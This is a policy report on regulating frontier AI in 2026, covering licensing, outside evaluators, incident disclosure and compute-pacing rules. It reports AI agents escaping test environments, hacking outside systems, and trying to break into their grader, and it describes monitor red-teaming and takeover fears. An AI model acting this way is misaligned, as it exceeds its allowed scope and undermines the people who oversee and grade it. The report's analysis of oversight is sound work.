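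People also disagree about which government should act. Lehane supports state laws until Congress passes a national one, and hopes that similar rules in several states will become a baseline for Congress to adopt, which he calls "reverse federalism". Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, reply that Congress has to take charge because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, thinks Congress is unprepared and suggests a bipartisan commission like those that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks, although she would take some steps immediately. A state can require reports and audits, but it cannot negotiate with China and has little access to classified intelligence. So far, however, the only US laws on frontier safety are state laws.

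### What European and state law allows

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so this is not quite a licence, but they risk official intervention afterwards.

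The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they prevail, the EU will be unable to punish a company for what its model does during development, though it could still punish the company for what the same model does to customers.

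California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are weaker. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no law requires a company's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A developer in California could therefore publish a poor safety plan, follow it and stay within the law.

States have begun to prepare the institutions that stricter rules would need. In September OpenAI endorsed two bills that California's legislature had just passed. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and be independent. OpenAI had earlier declined to support some of that session's AI bills, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

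### Licensing in practice, without a licensing law

The US federal government now has something close to a licensing system for AI, although Congress never voted for one. On June 2, 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can hack. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that a developer may then ask whether its unreleased model qualifies for special treatment. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

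The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, and an article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created it without statutory authority. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that the government benchmark is what a workable mandatory regime would need.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. Anthropic had to withdraw both models for all users, and they became available again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

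The government's evidence appears to have been thin. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the government apparently acted because Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, writes that the government justified its action with verbal evidence and that nobody reported an evaluation led by experts.

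The legal basis was also doubtful. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, applying this rule to a chatbot is a stretch, because the outputs a foreign user might obtain do not exist yet and BIS has said that potential access alone does not count as an export. The Commerce Department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had abandoned a year earlier.

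On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though no order required this. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default". CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who said that by mid-July officials were also deciding which organisations got early access to new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

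In early August the administration finished its voluntary framework and kept it private. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The centre is left-leaning, but Cato reached much the same conclusion, calling the result a "licensing system in disguise". Two months later, Conner (2026) still could not establish in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether companies may share their models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release the details.

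The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, did not fill the gap. Basu reports that the one-page accord asks for four layers of checks, some by outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, so a signatory that skipped its audits would mainly risk embarrassment. The accord does mention future "laws or regulations". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

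| Step | Anthropic's proposal | EU law | US federal practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above a compute threshold | General-purpose models; the strictest duties normally begin at 10^25 FLOP | Models that qualify on a classified hacking benchmark; other criteria unpublished |
| What the developer submits | The model for testing, and prompt incident reports | Notice of the model, safety documents and incident reports | Access for up to 30 days before release |
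| Who tests | A government agency or authorised private firms | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | Federal agencies |
| What standard applies | No unacceptable risk in four named areas | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks | Unpublished |
| Who decides | The government, before release | The developer at first; the Commission can intervene later | The administration, often by informal request |
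| How a model leaves the market | The government reverses the release | The Commission restricts or withdraws it | Export controls, as with Fable 5 |

The events of June are good evidence that a government can take a leading model off the market within days when the company obeys. They give little evidence that it can do so lawfully and for sound reasons, as it would have to do repeatedly for a licensing system to last for decades.

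### Whether regulators know enough to set a standard

A licence requires a standard, and researchers do not yet agree on how to show that a frontier model is safe. Amodei concedes much of this and, drawing on experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, warns that a company following a fixed list of requirements could easily spend 95% of its effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Such mistakes are much harder to correct in a law than in a company's policy.

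The comparison with aviation shows how large the problem is. For large passenger aircraft, regulators want a catastrophic system failure to be so unlikely that it would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the known failure rates of its parts. They have no comparable method for billions of weights, so an AI tester depends mostly on trials. If testers make *n* independent attempts to obtain dangerous help and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about

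3 ÷ *n*.

Even if testers try 3,000 attacks on a model and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be one in a thousand, and a popular model's users can easily try a thousand times. The calculation also assumes that attackers will use the same kinds of tricks as the testers, which is optimistic.

Supporters of licensing can reply that other regulators also work with imperfect evidence. Drug agencies approve medicines after trials on a few thousand patients and later withdraw some of them. An AI regulator could ask whether a new model adds much to what people can already do with existing ones. It could also approve a release in stages, so that companies defending important systems get the model before the public. Amodei's problem would be smaller for an agency that could revise its tests than for a legislature that wrote them into law. But American agencies often need a year or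 more to make a rule, and courts can strike it down.

Leicht's objection to early regulation is also somewhat weaker now. In 2024 the dangers were mostly forecasts, but by June 2026 Amodei could point to Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability. When officials became alarmed that month, they acted even though they had no standard. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS, and blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and therefore hired no experts. That is a strong argument for developing tests and hiring staff now, even if the first standards are crude.

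### Capture and political misuse

A licence may protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and safety teams that a start-up cannot. That makes some people suspicious when Anthropic and OpenAI ask for regulation. They had more reason for suspicion in August, when the leading companies met officials at the White House about the framework while smaller developers complained about a rulebook that the government was keeping private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The FAA is not a reassuring precedent either, because it lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the certification work. Congressional investigators criticised that arrangement after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people.

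An article in the national security publication War on the Rocks argues that this objection "gets the problem backwards". It contends that, without a proper institution, private companies' unvalidated claims already decide what the public may use, which is what capture means. If Amazon's report did prompt the withdrawal of Fable 5, the June case supports this view. Lehane's answer is to exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. Neither reply removes the risk that a few large regulated companies will shape the tests to suit themselves. Publishing the criteria would help, because small companies could see what they have to do and outsiders could challenge a biased test.

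Political misuse is harder to prevent. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that when a company needs government approval to earn revenue, officials can extract concessions unrelated to safety, including limits on speech. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other's. The administration could also block one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

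The treatment of Anthropic shows why such fears are reasonable. The company had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February over being designated a "supply chain risk". Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June order reflected a concern for safety or an attempt to crush a disliked company. Without visible evidence, even a justified decision is less credible.

Amodei would restrict the blocking power to his four dangers and add protections against favouritism. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but would build free-speech protections into any licensing regime. Since a 1965 case about film censorship,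 American officials who screen speech in advance have had to decide quickly and justify a refusal before a judge.

These protections work best when the government issues a formal order, because a court cannot easily review a request that a company has accepted. OpenAI, for example, delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. A statute could forbid officials from seeking delays outside the formal process, or require companies to publish every such request.

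RANE also worries that delays will help Chinese rivals. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the frontier by 93 days, so a 30-day review would equal about a third of that lead. That delay is significant, but a developer could shorten it by giving the regulator access while still refining the model.

### Models that companies use before release

A company's staff may use a new model for months to write code and do AI research before customers see it, and a release licence would not cover that use. A check at release comes in time if the danger is that someone will misuse the model, but too late if the danger is that the company will lose control of it or use it to start recursive self-improvement. A strict release test might make this problem worse, because a company that could not sell its best model would still have strong reasons to use it internally.

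The hacking incidents that drew the European Commission's attention happened during this stage. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said afterwards that companies' voluntary reports had not been enough. He called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and better information about how companies use models internally. Lehane supports a narrower requirement that companies warn any organisation whose protected systems a model has broken into during development or testing. Under both proposals, the authorities would learn of harm after it occurred.

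ARI's plan would let the government intervene earlier. The government could ask a court to halt development or internal use as well as release. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research and how well people were overseeing it. They would also have to report any major change within four business days, because a company might otherwise automate much of its research just after one report and not mention it for three months.

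Requiring a licence for each internal model would be much harder. Developers produce many intermediate versions during training and change them constantly, so a regulator that had to approve each one would either stop the work or approve versions it had not examined. Licensing the company's procedures and requiring tests at a few important points would be more practical. OpenAI already required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model acts as its developers intend, before wider internal use. A law could make that kind of test compulsory. To enforce it, the regulator would need to know that a new model existed and what employees were doing with it, which is one reason Amodei and Baird both want evaluators embedded in the companies.

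## What outsiders can see inside AI companies

Usually only the company can tell a regulator that a new internal model exists. Other limits also depend on companies. When a rule sets a threshold for training compute, the developer calculates the compute, and a licensing body tests the version of a model the developer hands over. Limiting the pace of development requires measuring it, and the most recent evidence comes from models that nobody outside the company has used. Outsiders can use chip sales and power consumption to estimate roughly how much computing a company does, but not how capable its unreleased models are.

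### How information gets out

| Channel | What outsiders see | Who controls access | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | The company's own tests, arguments and conclusions | The company | Anything the law does not require |
| Incident notices | What went wrong in one case | The company, unless a victim or outside tester speaks first | Cases outside its legal duties, and details of the rest |
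| Whistleblowers | Whatever an employee knows and will risk disclosing | The employee | Nothing directly, but it can limit how many staff know |
| Audits | The records needed to check particular claims | The company by contract, or a law | Records outside the agreed scope |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal data and staff, over weeks or months | So far, the company | Individual requests, and evidence in the public account |

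Published reports can be detailed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages and covers an internal "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. But a company can only report what it knows. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the company disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse.

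A company also chooses its wording. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where the company gave a central estimate of just under twofold and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher.

Whistleblowers can correct outsiders' mistaken impressions of a company without its consent. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on a training team may see more than they do without being protected. Regulators also can't assume that a lack of reports means there is no danger, because employees may have kept quiet to protect their careers.

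Audits are more systematic but usually narrow. In October 2026, the nonprofit evaluation group METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

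Embedded evaluators stay longer and can follow up on what they find. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had agreed to give METR employee-level access to its internal systems. METR's two reviews that autumn show how much the terms of access matter.

### A review of the company's written case

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) was low. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions before publication.

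Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

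That is weak reassurance for the long term. If the models are safe mainly because they are limited, the conclusion must be rechecked for each more capable model. The public report would also have given readers too favourable a view of the monitoring that is supposed to help.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had far more access for its November review. Between August 12 and October 29, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked inside the company and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

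METR still had less access than an employee. Anthropic could decline requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa explains. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use it. Someone who looked only at released models could mistake the recent gains for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

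METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later change look larger.

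Most of the METR team concluded, partly from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

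METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge METR's conclusion that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

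Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason for not publishing the evidence is self-interested but sound, since a public explanation of how to accelerate AI research would work against any attempt to slow it. It is a much weaker reason for not showing the evidence to a government in confidence.

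METR's independence also has limits. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Holding several companies' secrets also makes an evaluator a target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

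### How much faster the researchers are working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability in her account depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from efficiency, so efficiency has to improve three times as fast. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour and experiments matter equally:

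research output = √(labour × compute for experiments).

If AI does not increase the compute available for experiments, tripling the output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, and she thinks the figure may now be about 10 because researchers have already found the easiest improvements.

Her estimate is close to the average in informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, where staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since people vote by feel and a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more.

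The formula also assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that some of it came from reinforcement learning, which allowed the same effort to produce more progress. He takes the METR findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He points out that a shortage of compute for experiments has not prevented a doubling but could still slow progress later.

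### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic also publishes its own figures. In September it estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The rise is so large that it probably reflects a real change, but the exact share depends on what counts as "leading" a task. A company that defines the term and uses its own models to rate the work can easily produce a misleading number without meaning to. Some forecasters have still extrapolated the trend, including one quoted by Mowshowitz who expects Claude to lead most of Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

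Other measures are even further from what a regulator would want to know. Infobae reported in October that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This shows how the work is done, but a company can write a lot of code without making its models much better.

In its February risk report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and questions that were too coarse, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. An outsider who saw only the published conclusion would not have noticed the survey's problems.

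### When the tests stop working

Better access does not help much if nobody has a good test. Models now score so high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the results no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR's benchmark comparison is starting to have the same problem.

METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In the original version of the measure, this length doubled about every four months. Testing a model on work that would take a person weeks requires paying someone to do it or estimating how long it would take. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

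METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

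How well models can judge what to research next matters for limits on recursive self-improvement. If they are still poor at it, the need for human researchers slows progress. But experts have to grade the tests of this judgement, so the tests are slow and small, and a regulator could easily miss the point at which models become good enough. The UK AI Security Institute concluded in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

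### What two incidents show about disclosure

OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the breach because it was defending itself at the time, so OpenAI was not the only possible source of information. METR later published a brief investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the case to the US Senate on September 30. Outsiders therefore learned a good deal about the incident, although, according to McCandlish, a threshold of 10^26 operations had excluded it from the rules.

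The Australian case went worse. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government apparently depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened. The delay of roughly three months was about as long as the best open-weight model has recently lagged behind the frontier. A government that learns of a dangerous ability that late may have little time before anyone can download a model that has it.

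A law requiring prompt notice would help only after a company had found the incident. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude on July 30, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth case, from January. The company found it in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious, and described the fourth case publicly on September 9.

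Nearly all of that eight-month delay came before Anthropic knew it had anything to report. A useful law would therefore have to require companies to keep complete records and search them regularly. Letting outsiders choose some of the records would also help, since a request from METR exposed a gap in the company's own search.

Outsiders also need the transcripts to check a company's explanation of what went wrong. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins promptly once it found them, but the explanation it first gave Congress understated the problem. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company wrote to Congress that a misconfigured test explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, and later retreated from this. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described both a security failure and problems with the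 models' alignment.

### Whether a warning would come in time

Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold that works as a rough test of this. As Cotra explains, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

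If the models did cross the threshold by mid-July, the public learned of it 16 weeks late. At double the former pace, 16 weeks of progress equals more than seven months at the old rate. A government that needed a year's notice of a gradual trend and had started watching early could tolerate that delay, but it would be far too long if one new model could take over most of the research.

An embedded evaluator can shorten this delay, and probably could have given a government useful warning in 2026. METR's access also changed the minds of its own team, who had not expected a substantial acceleration. But that access covered only one company, which had chosen to cooperate. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader METR pilot that also included Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its assessment window lasted only a month. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR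 warned that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. A company with something alarming to hide could also refuse to let evaluators in.

The law would therefore have to require companies to give an outside body access before that body could be relied on to notice that a limit was needed. The evidence would also have to reach someone with the power to act. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the full report without revealing it to competitors. A standing arrangement would be faster. Evaluators could send a government agency the same internal measurements every month, along with any change in how the company calculated them, and the agency could decide in advance which results would require it to step in.

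## Rules that slow the pace of development

An agency that received monthly measurements from inside AI companies would still need a rule to apply to those measurements. Pacing rules limit how fast a company may improve its models, including those it never sells.

### From a pause letter to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause. Well-known researchers signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Amodei still thinks researchers would have wasted the time, and compares studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period to studying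 human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). People who disagree about when to slow development can still support building the tools to do it.

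In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development and gave two reasons. Progress had become much faster since about the summer because AI was doing more of the AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed that each company allow embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek limits with authoritarian states. In a November essay, he turned much of this into an outline for American legislation.

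### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei rejects stopping or even pausing AI development because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. A pause would provide time and show China that the United States was serious. The two governments could then negotiate a joint slowdown, such as the one in the group's *AI 2040* plan. If China seemed determined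 to race anyway, Lifland would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Much of this dispute is about how long alignment research will take, which nobody has a good way to predict. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Amodei has to believe in careful engineering, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to raise the industry's standards. That is a reason to examine Amodei's optimism closely, though it does not make him wrong.

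A full pause has the practical advantage of being easy to check. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, so that any training run would break the rule. They regard this as a stopgap until the government is ready to enforce rules that let some training resume.

### Capping the share of compute spent on capabilities

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes the most detailed of those rules, a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes towards making its models more capable. The company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the user and, where relevant, the model, code and data. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs. Any work that improved capabilities would count towards the cap, even if it also made models safer. The company would publish the split about every two weeks,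 and an independent auditor would verify it.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Research and training that improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
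| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work, including the customer use that feeds back into training, falls from 66% of the company's compute to 20%. The company would also have well over twice as much compute for paying customers, which might make the rule easier to accept.

In a blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of extremely fast progress in AI research done by AI) by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to put more durable rules in place.

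Lowering the share of compute used for capabilities work from 66% to 15% cuts that compute by a factor of 4.4. Under Cotra's square-root formula for research output, if people did all the research, output would fall by a factor of the square root of 4.4, to about half its former level. If AI did all the research using the same pool of compute, the cap would reduce labour as well as experiments, and output would fall to less than a quarter. The cap therefore has more effect as AI takes over the work, as a rule against recursive self-improvement should.

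A fixed percentage also weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent growth in chip sales, 15% of it would equal 66% of the original total after about 19 months. A cap that had to last for decades would need a falling percentage or a limit on chip-hours.

The audit is the hard part. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company under pressure to cheat, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allowed. No auditor has shown that even this accuracy is possible at a frontier company, and METR's planned check at Anthropic never took place.

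Two of the loopholes worry Dean and Larsen most. A company could have capabilities work done on outside compute that its logs do not cover, or it could label such work as something else. For example, it could present a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably as safety research. Managers could drift into this without telling a direct lie. Companies would therefore have to state explicitly that they were doing neither, preferably in a financial disclosure or another document that carries legal liability. They would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute reported as non-capabilities work were used for disguised work, 30 random picks would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If the share were only 2%, the chance would be 45%, though it would rise with each new report. An auditor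 would still have to recognise the disguised work from its description.

In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way to avoid much of this sorting. A company would spend at least 70% of its compute on customers and 25% on safety research, and publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. Anyone could then see whether the "safety" work was improving capabilities, and a company would gain little from discoveries it had to give away. But publication would also give those discoveries to Chinese developers, so the rule could speed up the competitors that American officials worry about most.

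### Making new models wait

Amodei wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the November essay's proposal, as Lifland quotes it, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait would give people time to study each model before companies use it to help build the next one. A ban on all use of AI in AI research would be impractical, because companies have used AI for small parts of that research for years.

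An evaluator would need to know when the company finished training a model and what staff had used it for since. The evaluator could learn much of this from access logs, but not whether code the model wrote for a product later helped a researcher. The word "significantly" is another weakness, because a company could make many small upgrades, none large enough to start a new waiting period. It could also have the new model do safety research that produced better training methods.

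The AI Futures Project modelled a wait that applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027, which sets aside the problem of small upgrades. Under that generous assumption, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The first delay is about as long as the wait, which makes sense because researchers would always be working with models they could otherwise have used two or three months earlier. The delay then grows because AI does more of the later research.

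Lifland and colleagues had earlier suggested that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months before. This would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. But staff would have to leave a much better model unused for most of a year, and they would be more tempted to use it as models improved faster.

### Limits based on loss or capability

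OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, offers a measure that companies could share. This is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text:

loss = −(average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI uses its own code for this test and keeps it out of the training data.

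GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 reached a loss of 0.91, or 40%, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Models began to produce major results in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

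OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review in December, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

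Developers may not have long to agree. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

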